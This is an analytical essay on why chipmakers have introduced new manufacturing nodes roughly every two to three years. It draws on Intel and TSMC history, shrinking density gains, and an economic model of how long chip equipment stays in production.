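# Why chipmakers have kept to Moore's law's two-year cadence, and whether it can last

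## What Moore's law says, and how a chip generation is developed, used and retired

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a chemist who went on to co-found Intel, published its first version in 1965. Since then, chipmakers have fairly steadily brought a new generation of manufacturing technology into production every two or three years, and each generation fits more transistors into the same area of silicon. Companies decide when to begin work on a generation, how much to spend on it and when to start selling its chips. No law of physics sets the interval between generations, so it needs an economic explanation as well as a technical one.

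### Chips, wafers and nodes

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which metal wiring connects many transistors (billions, on a modern processor) so that they can store data and compute. Manufacturers build chips on wafers, round slices of silicon that now measure 300 millimetres across. They print the same circuit many times on each wafer, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies, each holding one circuit. In the printing step, called lithography, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Later steps etch that pattern into the material beneath or lay new material on top. Finer patterns allow smaller transistors.

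Flaws ruin some of the dies, and the share that work is the yield. In the early 1960s, many potential customers thought yields would be too low for integrated circuits to be practical. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled their argument that only 10 to 20 percent of single transistors worked, so a circuit of eight would work with a probability of 0.2 to the eighth power, or about three times in a million. This calculation wrongly assumes that each transistor fails independently. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that a defect takes up space and can ruin two neighbouring transistors at once, so packing transistors close together adds little risk. By his account, yields rose from around 20 percent in the 1970s to 80 or 90 percent by 2015.

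A chip factory is called a fab. Intel both designs and makes chips, whereas a foundry makes chips that other companies design. The largest foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report.

A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N2. It includes the machines, materials and steps used to make chips, and the rules designers must follow to use the technology. The cadence is the time between the start of volume production on one leading node and on the next. The density step is the factor by which transistors per unit area increase between those nodes. Node names don't reliably indicate the cadence or the density step. Engineers once named nodes after memory chips, and from the early 1990s after the size of a feature on the chip, but the names stopped matching any real length long ago. On "5-nanometre"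 chips, neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart and neighbouring metal lines are 36 nanometres apart, according to industry roadmap figures cited in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

A new node requires both development and capital spending. Development spending covers the research and engineering that make the process work, and is the same whether the company then makes a thousand wafers or a million. Capital spending buys factories and machines, and grows with the number of wafers the company wants to produce. Capital spending is much larger. In 2025 TSMC spent NT$1,272 billion on plant and equipment, about five times the NT$246 billion it spent on research and development. The research figure also covers packaging and older technologies, so yearly development spending on leading nodes is lower still. In July 2026 TSMC raised its capital budget for the year to between $60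 billion and $64 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A company can often move a machine to another node, but it cannot recover the money it spent developing the old node.

### What Moore predicted, and what others added

In 1965 integrated circuits were expensive parts that mostly went to the military. Moore, who ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that they would become the cheap option. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one costs less. Past a certain point, the yield drops and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had been roughly doubling each year, and Moore projected that it would reach 1,000 by 1970, at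 a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. His original claim therefore concerns the number of components at which each one is cheapest, although engineers could always have fitted more at a higher cost per component.

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, checked the forecast and broke the growth down by source. On the yearly-doubling trend, complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959, which is sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mainly eliminating unused space between components. Because very little of that space remained, Moore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

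Moore's two-year figure is rounded. By his figures, larger chips and finer lines had supplied a little over nine of the sixteen doublings, and at that rate a doubling would take about 21 months. Moore later recalled that, for simplicity, he had rounded the share due to clever design up to half, which lengthens the doubling time from one year to two. He also expected yearly doubling to continue for five more years, because Intel was preparing a dense new kind of memory chip. But stray radiation turned out to corrupt the data in it, and the slowdown came at once.

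Many people quote 18 months instead of two years. "I never said 18 months," Moore said in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*. In a remark that The Chip Letter reproduces, he traced the figure to Dave House, an Intel colleague, who reasoned that if chips doubled in complexity every two years and transistors also got faster, computer performance would double every 18 months. The figure does fit memory chips. Kenneth Flamm's 2004 presentation, *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, shows that their capacity quadrupled about every three years, equivalent to doubling every 18 months.

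Flamm, an economist, also describes the law's later role as an "unofficial schedule for introduction of new technology", which is the sense relevant to the cadence. In the textbook case, a new node shrinks the features on a chip by 30 percent in each direction. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each device takes half the area and density doubles. Moore wrote that the industry long introduced such a node every three years, then moved to every two. The older interval agrees with the 1975 breakdown, in which finer lines contributed a factor of 32 in sixteen years, or one doubling every 3.2 years. So when Moore first forecast a doubling every two years, new nodes were arriving about every three years. His forecast counted components per chip and relied on chips getting bigger, so it is separate from the later two-year cadence of nodes, even though the interval is the same.

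Separating these claims avoids much of the argument over whether Moore's law is dead. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, the analyst G. Dan Hutcheson (2025) declares it dead because the cost of each unit of wafer area now rises faster than density does. His argument is about cost, and new nodes can still arrive on time even if he is right. They can also bring smaller density gains. TSMC expects its next full node, A14, to raise chip density by close to 20 percent over N2. At that rate, doubling density would take nearly four nodes.

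### The life of a node

TSMC has nodes of every age in hand at once, so its recent statements show each stage.

A node begins as research, in which engineers try out transistor designs, materials and lithography methods without committing to a product. In 2025, for example, TSMC was running exploratory studies for nodes beyond A14. Development is a much larger effort. Engineers settle the sequence of manufacturing steps, then repeatedly run test wafers to find out why dies fail. A14 is at this stage. In July 2026 TSMC reported a yield close to 90 percent on a 256-megabit test memory, about two years before the planned start of volume production. Customers were already submitting designs.

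The next stage is risk production, in which the foundry makes early wafers for customers before it has finished proving the process. The customers accept that some wafers may be useless. TSMC has scheduled risk production of A14 for 2027 and volume production for 2028.

The next stage is the ramp, an expensive period when the company fills factories with machines and raises output while yields are still improving. N2 entered volume production in 2025 but brought in only 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30 percent for N3 and 33 percent for N5, the two previous nodes. TSMC expected N2's ramp to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin (the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs) in the second half of the year.

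A node reaches maturity when yields are high and output is large, which can take longer than its time as the maker's most advanced node in volume production. N3 went into production in 2022. In April 2026 TSMC's managers said they expected N3's gross margin to reach the company average only in the second half of that year, according to a transcript reposted by Futunn, a financial news site. By then N2 had replaced N3 as TSMC's most advanced node. Some of the delay came from a rise in the average itself, from 56 percent in 2024 to almost 68 percent by mid-2026, and a node below the average can still be very profitable. Even so, a good part of the return on N3 came after N2 had replaced it.

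TSMC depreciates its machines over five years, their expected useful life, which means it spreads their price over that period instead of charging it all to the year of purchase. N3 is approaching the five-year mark, according to SemiWiki, an industry site, which expects margins to rise as a result because the machines will keep working after their cost has left the books. In 2025 depreciation came to NT$680 billion, or 18 percent of TSMC's revenue.

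Chipmakers retire nodes slowly, and often only in part. TSMC is converting N5 machines in Taiwan to make N3 wafers, and it shifts capacity among N7, N5 and N3 as demand changes. It is also adding capacity on much older nodes for image sensors and car chips. In the 1997 Scientific American interview, Moore explained why memory makers rarely shut a plant. Once they have paid for the building and hired the engineers, they are better off selling chips at any price above the cost of making one more, even if that price is too low to recover their investment. A node's production life, the time it spends making chips, can therefore last far longer than its time as the most advanced node.

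### Six years of work for each node

On the July 2026 call, C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity for it and ramping it up "now takes five to seven years". As head of the market leader, Wei had a motive to stress the difficulty to investors, and when an analyst then asked about Samsung, Intel and a newcomer called TeraFab, he answered that there is no shortcut. But the company's earlier documents support his figure. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* lists A14 as already in development, with "full development" due to continue in 2025. Volume production in 2028 would come at least four years after that work began, and Wei's five to seven years also include the ramp that follows.

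A company with a lead time that long cannot finish one node before it starts the next and still bring one out every two years. Suppose each node takes six years and a new one begins every two. At any moment one project is in its first two years, another in its middle two and a third in its last two. In general,

$$\text{projects under way} = \frac{\text{lead time}}{\text{cadence}},$$

which for five to seven years and a two-year cadence gives an average of 2.5 to 3.5. The oldest of them may already be ramping in the factory, which leaves two or three in development proper. (At a three-year cadence, which is what TSMC's dates of 2022, 2025 and 2028 for N3, N2 and A14 amount to, the average falls to about two.)

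TSMC followed much the same pattern in 2025. N2 was entering volume production while engineers worked on its yield, A14 was in development, and researchers were studying what might follow. A16 was also in development, but it is closer to an extension of N2 than to a full generation, because it reuses N2's design rules and adds a new way of delivering power from the back of the wafer. Generations have long overlapped like this. In 2005, Moore said he had always been able to see how the industry would manage the next two or three generations.

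The same formula shows that a long lead time does not dictate the cadence. If each node takes six years of work, a company could bring out a node every year by running six projects at once, or one every five years with little more than a single team. Companies can choose the interval only within limits, because engineers on a later node need what their colleagues learned on the one before, and machine suppliers have their own timetables.

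Their choice also matters to people who forecast AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and price-performance is the number of operations per second a chip can perform per dollar of its price. Denser nodes have been one source of better price-performance, so anyone who projects training compute several years ahead has to make assumptions about when the next nodes will arrive and how much they will improve price-performance.

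A yearly cadence would mean paying for twice as many development projects as a two-year one, and each node would be superseded as the most advanced while its production was still ramping up. A five-year cadence would avoid most of that spending but give up density. If each node doubles density, as in the textbook case, a decade of two-year nodes multiplies it by 32 and a decade of five-year nodes by only 4, although engineers with five years to work would presumably aim for a bigger step. These drawbacks do not explain why the balance settled near two years, for different companies and over several decades, rather than at one or five.

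## How regular the cadence has been

Over the long run, the leading chipmakers have averaged a new node every two to three years, though individual gaps have ranged from one to seven years. The gain from each node has varied too. In the past decade, nodes have still arrived every two to three years, but each has added far less density than earlier nodes did.

### Four measures

Besides the cadence and the density step, progress can be measured by transistors per chip and cost per transistor. Transistors per chip equals density times chip area, so it can grow while density stays the same if companies make bigger chips. Cost per transistor also depends on yield and the price of processing a wafer, so it can rise even when the other three measures improve.

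The cadence and the density step together determine how long density takes to double:

$$\text{doubling time} = \text{cadence} \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(\text{density step})}$$

At a two-year cadence, density doubles every two years if each node brings the textbook twofold increase. If each node multiplies density by only 1.4, doubling takes 4.1 years, even though every node still arrives on time.

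### Intel from 1971 to 2007

In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (2013), the economist Unni Pillai dated fourteen Intel nodes, each by the first microprocessor that Intel released on it. They run from 10 micrometres in 1971 to 0.045 micrometres (45 nanometres) in 2007. Pillai treats the node names as transistor lengths, and by that measure the length shrank 222-fold.

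Fourteen nodes have thirteen gaps between them, so 36 years works out at about 2.8 years per gap. Density rises with the square of the shrink, and 222 squared is about 49,000, or 15.6 doublings. Density therefore doubled about every 2.3 years. But these averages combine two very different periods, which split neatly at 1989:

| Period | Average time between nodes | Average density step | Time for density to double |
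|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1989 | 4.5 years | 3.2 | 2.7 years |
| 1989–2007 | 2.0 years | 2.0 | 2.0 years |

In the first period, Intel's processors moved to new nodes rarely and in big steps. One gap lasted seven years, from 1982 to 1989. Some of this irregularity arises because Pillai dates nodes by Intel's processor releases. Memory chips were then the densest products and usually got the finest processes first, so a node could be in use for some time before Intel released a processor on it.

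Economists usually date the change from a three-year to a two-year cadence to about 1995. Dale Jorgenson described the change in 2001, and Pillai takes Intel's dates as confirming it. The average gap between those dates was 3.4 years up to 1995 and 2.0 years afterwards. But the two-year average for Intel's processors goes back to 1989, and the mid-1990s date fits the industry as a whole better than it fits Intel. Explanations for the change include faster innovation by equipment suppliers and the industry's shared roadmaps.

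Even in the regular period, launches did not come exactly two years apart. By calendar year, the nine gaps after 1989 were 2, 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2 years. Counting in whole years exaggerates the variation, since a launch in December and another the next month count as a year apart, but the actual gaps still varied around the two-year average.

The steady cadence did not bring steady gains for computer users, either. Pillai also tracked performance, or how fast a processor runs a standard set of programs, which grew by about 28 percent a year from 1971 to 1989, 50 percent a year in the 1990s and 23 percent a year from 2001 to 2008. New nodes still arrived about every two years in that last period. Performance growth slowed because Intel's established way of turning extra transistors into speed had made its chips too hot, and the replacement, putting several processor cores on one chip,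 used the extra transistors less effectively.

### Intel's delays

Intel's next three nodes came slightly more slowly, at an average interval of about 2.3 years. After 45 nanometres in late 2007, Intel launched 32-nanometre chips at the start of 2010, 22-nanometre chips in the spring of 2012 and 14-nanometre chips in the autumn of 2014. Intel had meant to start 14-nanometre production by the end of 2013, and in July 2015 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the cadence had become closer to two and a half years than two.

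The 10-nanometre node broke the pattern. Intel had planned it for 2016, but because yields stayed too low, it shipped only a small number of chips in 2018 and reached volume in 2019, five years after 14 nanometres. The node was also unusually ambitious, as Intel planned to make it 2.7 times as dense as the previous one. Over five years, that increase is equivalent to doubling density every 3.5 years, so Intel fell behind the old trend by less than the length of the gap suggests. During those five years, however, its customers were buying chips made on refinements of the 14-nanometre node.

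### TSMC since 2018

By then TSMC had taken the lead. It began volume production of N7 in the second quarter of 2018, with more than three times the logic density of its 16-nanometre node. N5 followed in 2020, with 80 percent more logic density than N7, according to TSMC. *TSMC to begin 5nm volume production next month* (Tyson, 2020) cited a Taiwanese trade report of an April start. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Ramps 5nm, Discloses 3nm to Pack Over a Quarter-Billion Transistors* reported that TSMC was targeting 1.7 times the density of N5 for N3, with volume production in the second half of 2022. Production began at the very end of that year. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, as C. C. Wei confirmed in remarks that appear in Wccftech's *TSMC’s CEO Calls Intel a Formidable Competitor but Says No Shortcuts Exist*.

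The table lists these nodes alongside TSMC's plans. If a node extends an existing one, which lets customers reuse much of their design work, the existing node is in brackets.

| Node | Volume production | Time since the previous full node | Density step |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | second quarter of 2018 | about 3 years (from 16 nm) | more than 3 (logic) |
| N5 | spring 2020 | 2 years | 1.8 (logic) |
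| N3 | end of 2022 | 2.7 years | 1.7 (logic) |
| N2 | fourth quarter of 2025 | about 3 years | just over 1.15 (whole chip) |
| A16 (N2) | late 2026 or 2027 | – | 1.08 to 1.10 over N2P, a refined N2 |
| A14 | 2028 | 2.25 to 3 years | close to 1.2 (whole chip) |
| A13 (A14) | 2029 | – | about 1.06 over A14 |
| A12 (A14) | 2029 | – | no figure announced |

The first gap depends on what counts as a node. TSMC's 10-nanometre node, N10, went into production about a year before N7. According to DV Hardware, N7 used 95 percent of the same equipment and had over 60 percent more logic density. If N10 is counted, the gap is one year and density rises by a factor of 1.6; if not, the gap is three years and density more than triples. The doubling time is under two years in both cases, which makes it a more reliable measure than the gap.

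The density column also mixes two measures. Logic density covers only the circuits that compute, whereas whole-chip density covers a typical mix that also includes memory and analogue circuits, which shrink much less. N3E, the version of N3 that most customers used, had about 1.6 times the logic density of N5, but a typical whole chip was only about 1.3 times as dense. So part of the drop from 1.7 to 1.15 in the table comes from the change of measure.

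Density gains have shrunk on either basis, however. A14 offers a little over 20 percent more logic density than N2, compared with 80 percent for N5 over N7. Whole-chip density rose by a factor of about 1.3 at N3 and 1.15 at N2, and TSMC plans a factor of about 1.2 at A14.

### The newest dates

TSMC (2024) announced that A16 would enter production in 2026. In April 2026 the Taipei Times (2026) reported that production was still due to start in the second half of the year, while TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026), citing Tom's Hardware, reported a delay to 2027. In August, Design & Reuse's *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4* reported that TSMC had finished development and would start mass production in the fourth quarter. The later report deserves more weight, though TSMC could start production in 2026 and still ship few wafers before 2027.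 Since A16 is an extension of N2, its date does not affect the cadence between full nodes.

The date of A14 matters more, and several reports have suggested that it will come early. In July 2026, *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reported that A14 was progressing faster than N2 had at the same stage and might enter mass production ahead of schedule. In September, *TSMC accélère* (Nerces, 2026) suggested that A14 could arrive as early as April 2027, nearly a year ahead of plan.

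That April date appears to refer to the factory's construction. According to 권 (2026), in *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축*, a Korean report based on information from the science park that hosts the site, construction of TSMC's A14 factory in Taichung is about six months ahead of schedule. The first of its four buildings is due to be finished in April 2027, with trial production to follow. The report still gives 2028 for volume production, and Wei kept to that date on the October 2026 earnings call, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*.

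Having a factory early gives TSMC more time to raise yields, so it could start volume production in late 2027, but 2028 is still the best estimate. Samsung has delayed its competing 1.4-nanometre node to 2029.

The two extensions planned for 2029, A13 and A12, are much smaller changes. TSMC (2026) introduced A13 as a direct shrink of A14. A13 shrinks the pattern to 97 percent of its size in each direction, and so to about 94 percent of its area, which accounts for the 6 percent saving that TSMC advertises. A12 adds power delivery from the back of the wafer to A14. N2U, a refinement of N2 due in 2028, will raise logic density by only 2 to 3 percent over N2P. Extensions like these let TSMC offer customers something new nearly every year while full nodes remain two to three years apart.

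### Doubling density now takes about a decade

A14 follows N2 by 2.25 to 3 years, depending on when in 2028 it starts. Multiplying that interval by the 3.8 nodes that density needs to double at a step of 1.2 gives

$$3.8 \times 2.25 \approx 8.6 \text{ years} \quad\text{to}\quad 3.8 \times 3 \approx 11.4 \text{ years},$$

or roughly 9 to 11 years, against two years for Intel between 1989 and 2007. An early A14 would not change the picture much. If volume production began in late 2027, two years after N2, density would still take 7.6 years to double at that pace. The preceding step was slower still. N2 added a little over 15 percent in about three years, and at that rate a doubling takes almost 15 years.

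Most of the slowdown comes from the smaller density increase with each generation. Lengthening the cadence from two years to three makes density take 1.5 times as long to double, while reducing the increase from 2-fold to 1.2-fold makes it take 3.8 times as long. A 1.2-fold increase means shrinking a circuit by 9 percent in each direction, compared with the textbook 30 percent.

The standard for a full node has loosened. According to TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips*, N6 had nearly 20 percent more logic density than N7. N6 was compatible with N7's design rules, and TSMC treated it as a refinement within the N7 family. A14 offers about the same gain, but TSMC presents it as a full node.

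The label is partly justified, because customers want more from a new node than density. TSMC expects A14 to use 25 to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed, and N5 used about 30 percent less than N7. The power saving has stayed about the same while the density gain has fallen sharply. A new node can still be worth having for chips that are limited more by heat and electricity than by area.

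Companies can also keep increasing the number of transistors per product quickly by using more silicon. Lithography machines can print only a limited area in one exposure, which caps the size of a single chip, so companies place several chips side by side in one package. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times that maximum area and plans to reach 14 times in 2028, with room for about ten large computing chips. That would multiply the area by 2.5 in about two years, far more than A14 adds through density. However, the extra area costs money because each added chip uses more of a wafer, whereas a denser node fits more transistors on the same wafer.

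### Whether Moore's law ever fitted the data

Long before the density step shrank, some critics doubted that the pattern was regular. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi argued that nobody needed to predict the law's end because "it never was valid". Tuomi argued that people had made the law appear to hold by changing its meaning and choosing data that fit.

It is easy to find a doubling that fits Moore's law, because both the quantity it describes and the chips used to measure it have changed. Moore first tracked the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, but by 1975 he was tracking the most complex chips available. In a 1979 paper he called the curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips he showed fell ten to a thousand times below it. Later writers applied the law to processor speed and then to computing power per dollar. Memory chips, the densest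 products, supplied the data points in the late 1970s, and microprocessors replaced them later.

Tuomi also found a problem in Moore's 1975 figures. The newest chip in them was a memory device holding 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but calculated as though it had about 64,000, the number needed to match his 1965 forecast. Larger chips and finer lines accounted for a factor of 640, and he credited the remaining factor of 100 to clever design.

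Clever design contributed a factor of 50 if the chip had 32,000 components, but only about 26 if it had 16,384. The lower figure is smaller than the 32 from finer lines, so Moore would have been wrong to call cleverness the largest contributor. But the overall doubling time would change little, because the lower count still gives fourteen doublings in sixteen years instead of sixteen, or one every 14 months instead of every 12. Moore's forecast of a slowdown is also unaffected, because it rested on the other two sources of growth. Tuomi questions the figure for finer lines as well, and calculates a 25-fold gain in density since 1961, compared with Moore's 32-fold gain since 1959. By either figure, density doubled about every three years.

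Intel's processors provide a longer test. The first, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and each 45-nanometre die of 2007 had 410 million, about 178,000 times as many. Doubling every two years for 36 years would have multiplied the count by 262,000, and doubling every 18 months would have multiplied it by 17 million. The popular 18-month version overestimates the growth by a factor of nearly 100, while the two-year version overestimates it by a factor of only 1.5, a very small error for a forecast over 36 years.

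Tuomi's criticism is stronger for the periods in between. From the 486 processor in 1989 to the Pentium II in 1997, Intel's transistor count rose from 1.2 million to 7.5 million, doubling only every three years. It then jumped to 42 million with the Pentium 4 in 2000, partly because Intel had moved fast memory onto the processor chip. New nodes arrived irregularly before 1989, while transistor counts were doubling almost exactly every two years, and began to average two years apart just as the counts fell behind. Tuomi's criticism therefore seriously weakens the idea that one law governs transistors, speed and cost together, but it does much less to weaken the narrower claim that new nodes have arrived at fairly regular intervals. Intel kept to such intervals for about 25 years, and TSMC has done so since 2018, at a somewhat slower pace.

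## Production life: how long a generation must earn before it is retired

A node is usually the most advanced for only two or three years, but it can stay in production for decades and earn much of its money after a newer node has overtaken it. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC still earned 34 percent of its wafer revenue from the N7 family, which dates from 2018, and older nodes.

A node keeps earning after a newer one replaces it at the leading edge, which complicates the usual explanation of the cadence, that a node must earn back its cost before the next one replaces it. How long a node has to earn is therefore a separate question from how often a new one should arrive, and economists have a fairly simple model for the first question.

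### How equipment repays its cost

In the 1990s, shops sold Intel processors that were one, two or even three years old alongside the newest ones. In *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry*, the economists Aizcorbe and Kortum (2004) argue that the best chip did not drive the others off the market because the money spent on equipment is sunk. The company cannot get it back, so any chip that sells for more than it costs to make is worth making. Moore gave a similar explanation for why memory makers rarely shut a plant.

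The model needs four quantities:

- $q$, the sunk cost of enough equipment to make one chip a year
- $c$, the cost of making each chip once the equipment is in place
- $g$, the yearly rate at which new equipment improves the quality of chips
- $r$, the discount rate, which makes money received later worth less than money received now

Buyers in the model care only about total quality, so one chip of quality 2 is worth the same to them as two chips of quality 1. Equipment bought at date $v$ makes chips of quality $e^{gv}$ for as long as it runs. Because newer equipment makes better chips, the price of a unit of quality, $P$, keeps falling, and so does the price of any particular chip.

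The owner stops production when the chip's price has fallen to the cost of making it. If that happens after $\tau$ years, the shutdown condition is

$$P(v+\tau)\,e^{gv} = c.$$

When progress is steady, every generation of equipment lasts the same number of years, $\tau$. Each new chip starts at a price of $c\,e^{g\tau}$, which falls at the rate $g$ until it reaches $c$.

Before buying the equipment, a company must expect to recover $q$ from the margins it will earn along the way. The investment condition is

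$$q = \int_0^{\tau} e^{-rs}\left(c\,e^{g(\tau-s)} - c\right)ds,$$

where the bracket is the margin on a chip that has been on sale for $s$ years. If the margins were worth more than $q$, other companies would build factories until the extra supply brought prices down. If they were worth less, nobody would build. Solving the integral and dividing by $c$ gives an equation for the production life $\tau$:

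$$\frac{q}{c} = \frac{e^{g\tau} - e^{-r\tau}}{g+r} - \frac{1 - e^{-r\tau}}{r}$$

A rough version is easier to interpret. The margin starts at about $cg\tau$ and shrinks to zero over $\tau$ years, so the total is close to the area of a triangle, $\tfrac{1}{2}cg\tau^2$. Setting this equal to $q$ gives

$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{2q}{cg}}.$$

Production life therefore gets longer when equipment is expensive and shorter when progress is fast, but less than proportionally in both cases.

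### A worked example

Aizcorbe and Kortum set $c$ at $75, an industry estimate for early Pentium processors, and $r$ at 7 percent. For $g$ they used 0.24, the growth rate of Intel's transistor counts around 1993, at which quality doubles every 2.9 years. They then raised $g$ to 0.58, at which quality doubles every 1.2 years.

The working paper lists the sunk cost $q$ as $486, but at that cost the equation gives a life of about six years, not the 3.8 years reported in the paper's text or the 3.7 in a table. No single value of $q$ reproduces all the paper's results exactly. A value of $150 is the better starting point because it comes close and gives almost exactly the launch price reported for the slower rate of progress.

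| Sunk cost ($q$) | Rate of progress ($g$) | Production life ($\tau$) | Launch price with many competing producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 0.24 | 3.6 years | $179 |
| $150 | 0.58 | 2.1 years | $259 |
| $300 | 0.24 | 4.9 years | $243 |
| $486 | 0.24 | 6.0 years | $313 |

Doubling the sunk cost lengthens the production life by only about a third, because the chipmaker recovers part of the extra cost through a higher launch price. Faster progress also raises the launch price, because newer chips undercut the product sooner and leave its maker less time to recover the same sunk cost.

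A sudden acceleration would even stop investment for a while. If $g$ jumped unexpectedly from 0.24 to 0.58, companies would need $259 for a new chip, but buyers would still pay only $179 for one of current quality. At the faster rate, companies would wait seven to eight months, without retiring any old equipment, until new equipment could make chips good enough to fetch the higher price.

In the first row of the table, the owner recovers about 85 percent of the sunk cost, in present value, within two years. A real node takes longer because its factories ramp up gradually, while the model's run at full capacity from the first day. The ramp moves earnings to later years, as it did for TSMC's N3, which makes a long production life more valuable than it is in the model.

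### Why a monopolist retires equipment at the same age

The model assumes many small competitors, although Intel dominated the processor market in the 1990s. Aizcorbe and Kortum show that a monopolist would retire equipment at exactly the same age as those competitors would.

They derive this result by treating investment as a way to save production costs. In the first row of the table, a new machine makes chips 2.4 times as good as those from the oldest machine still running. A company that adds one new machine can therefore shut 2.4 old ones and still produce the same total quality. It pays $75 a year to run the new machine at one chip a year and avoids about $179 a year in running costs on the old ones, a saving of $104 a year. The saving shrinks as the company retires its worst machines and the oldest remaining ones are better. It reaches zero after 3.6 years, because by then the machine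 is itself the oldest still running. The discounted savings add up to $150, the price of the machine.

This calculation does not depend on demand or market prices. Any company that wants to produce efficiently will make the same replacement, whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors.

A monopolist charges more than competing firms would, because running an extra machine would lower the price of all its chips. It therefore produces less and keeps every price higher by the same factor, which is 4.33 if demand is as sensitive to price as Aizcorbe and Kortum assume. A chip then launches at about $775 instead of $179, and the company drops it at $325 instead of $75. The old machine could still cover its own costs at that point, but its output would reduce revenue from the company's other chips by too much.

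The result depends on the assumption that the monopolist does not control the pace of technical progress. A company that could slow progress might want to, to protect the equipment it already owned, but the model does not include that choice.

### Intel's prices in the 1990s

Aizcorbe and Kortum tested the model on five families of Intel desktop processors. The prices and lifespans below are averages over the chips in each family. The last column gives the yearly fall in price, calculated from the launch price, exit price and lifespan.

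| Family | First launched | Launch price | Exit price | Years on sale | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | 1985 | $268 | $90 | 3.0 | 30% |
| 486 | 1989 | $656 | $102 | 2.75 | 49% |
| Pentium I | 1993 | $753 | $119 | 2.5 | 52% |
| Pentium II | 1997 | $739 | $153 | 1.75 | 59% |
| Pentium III | 1999 | $608 | $154 | 1.5 | 60% |

Transistor counts on Intel's chips grew by 24 percent a year from 1985 to 1994 and by 43 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. The model implies that after such an acceleration, prices should fall faster and chips should leave the market sooner, and both happened. It also implies that launch prices should rise, from $775 to about $1,070 in the paper's simulation, but actual launch prices fell.

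The paper suggests that sunk costs may have fallen at the same time, citing anecdotal reports that Intel was investing less in plant in the mid-1990s. To keep the launch price constant while $g$ rises from 0.24 to 0.58, $q$ must drop 57 percent, from $150 to about $65. The equation then gives a life of 1.5 years, which happens to match the Pentium III's, but anecdotes are weak evidence for such a large drop.

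The timing also doesn't fit the model well. Lifespans were already getting shorter before 1995, and the biggest change in how fast prices fell each year came between the 386 and the 486. The Pentium II lasted nine months less than the Pentium I, although transistor counts grew by only 22 percent a year between those families, slightly less than the 24 percent a year before the Pentium I. Clock speed, another measure of quality, did grow faster (34 percent a year, up from 22), so this evidence doesn't refute the model, but how well the model fits depends on the measure of quality used.

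The model's largest error is in how fast prices fall. In the model, a chip's price falls at the rate at which new chips improve, but Intel's prices fell much faster. Aizcorbe and Kortum suspect that the error comes from their assumption that all buyers value quality equally. If some buyers will pay a large premium for the best chip, its price drops sharply once a better one is available. The older explanation, that production gets cheaper with practice, cannot account for much of the decline. These processors cost less than $100 each to make, so even a large saving would have taken little off a launch price of $600 or more.

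In the journal version, Aizcorbe and Kortum (2005) claimed only "partial support" for Dale Jorgenson's idea that faster technical progress caused the faster price declines after 1995. That limited claim seems right. The test is also only indirect evidence about nodes, because it measures how long Intel sold a particular processor. Intel could use the same machines for the next processor, so a node normally stayed in production longer than the chips first made on it.

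### When Intel slowed down

If slower progress lengthens the life of equipment, Intel should have kept its machines longer when its cadence later began to slip, and in 2016 it said that it would.

Until 2016, Intel depreciated the machines in its fabs over four years. It then extended this to five, explaining in its 2015 annual report that the cadence had lengthened and that it was reusing more machinery from one node to the next. Intel's finance chief, Stacy Smith, said the decision followed "an in-depth analysis" of the cadence between nodes (quoted in McLellan, 2016, *Moore's Law from 50,000 Feet*). The change cut Intel's 2016 depreciation by about $1.5 billion.

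The change is about as large as one would expect. If each node doubles density and the cadence slips from two years to two and a half, as Intel's chief executive described in 2015, $g$ falls from 0.35 to 0.28. With the other values from the worked example, the production life then rises from 2.9 years to 3.3, or about 14 percent. Intel's accountants raised their estimate of machine life by 25 percent, but they work in whole years, and the re-use of machinery would have lengthened machine lives even at the old cadence.

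A depreciation period is partly a matter of judgement, as McLellan points out, and a longer one raises reported profit even if nothing in the factory changes. Intel's capital spending is better evidence. It fell by $2.8 billion in 2015, to $7.3 billion, and Intel said this was mainly because it planned to use the 14-nanometre node for longer, with a third line of processors on it. Part of the drop was temporary, since Intel's *Q4 FY2015 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2016) gives a budget of $9.5 billion for 2016.

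In January 2023 Intel lengthened the depreciation period for some of its fab machinery again, from five years to eight. This change fits the model badly, because Intel was then trying to speed up, with a plan for five nodes in four years, and faster progress ought to shorten the life of equipment.

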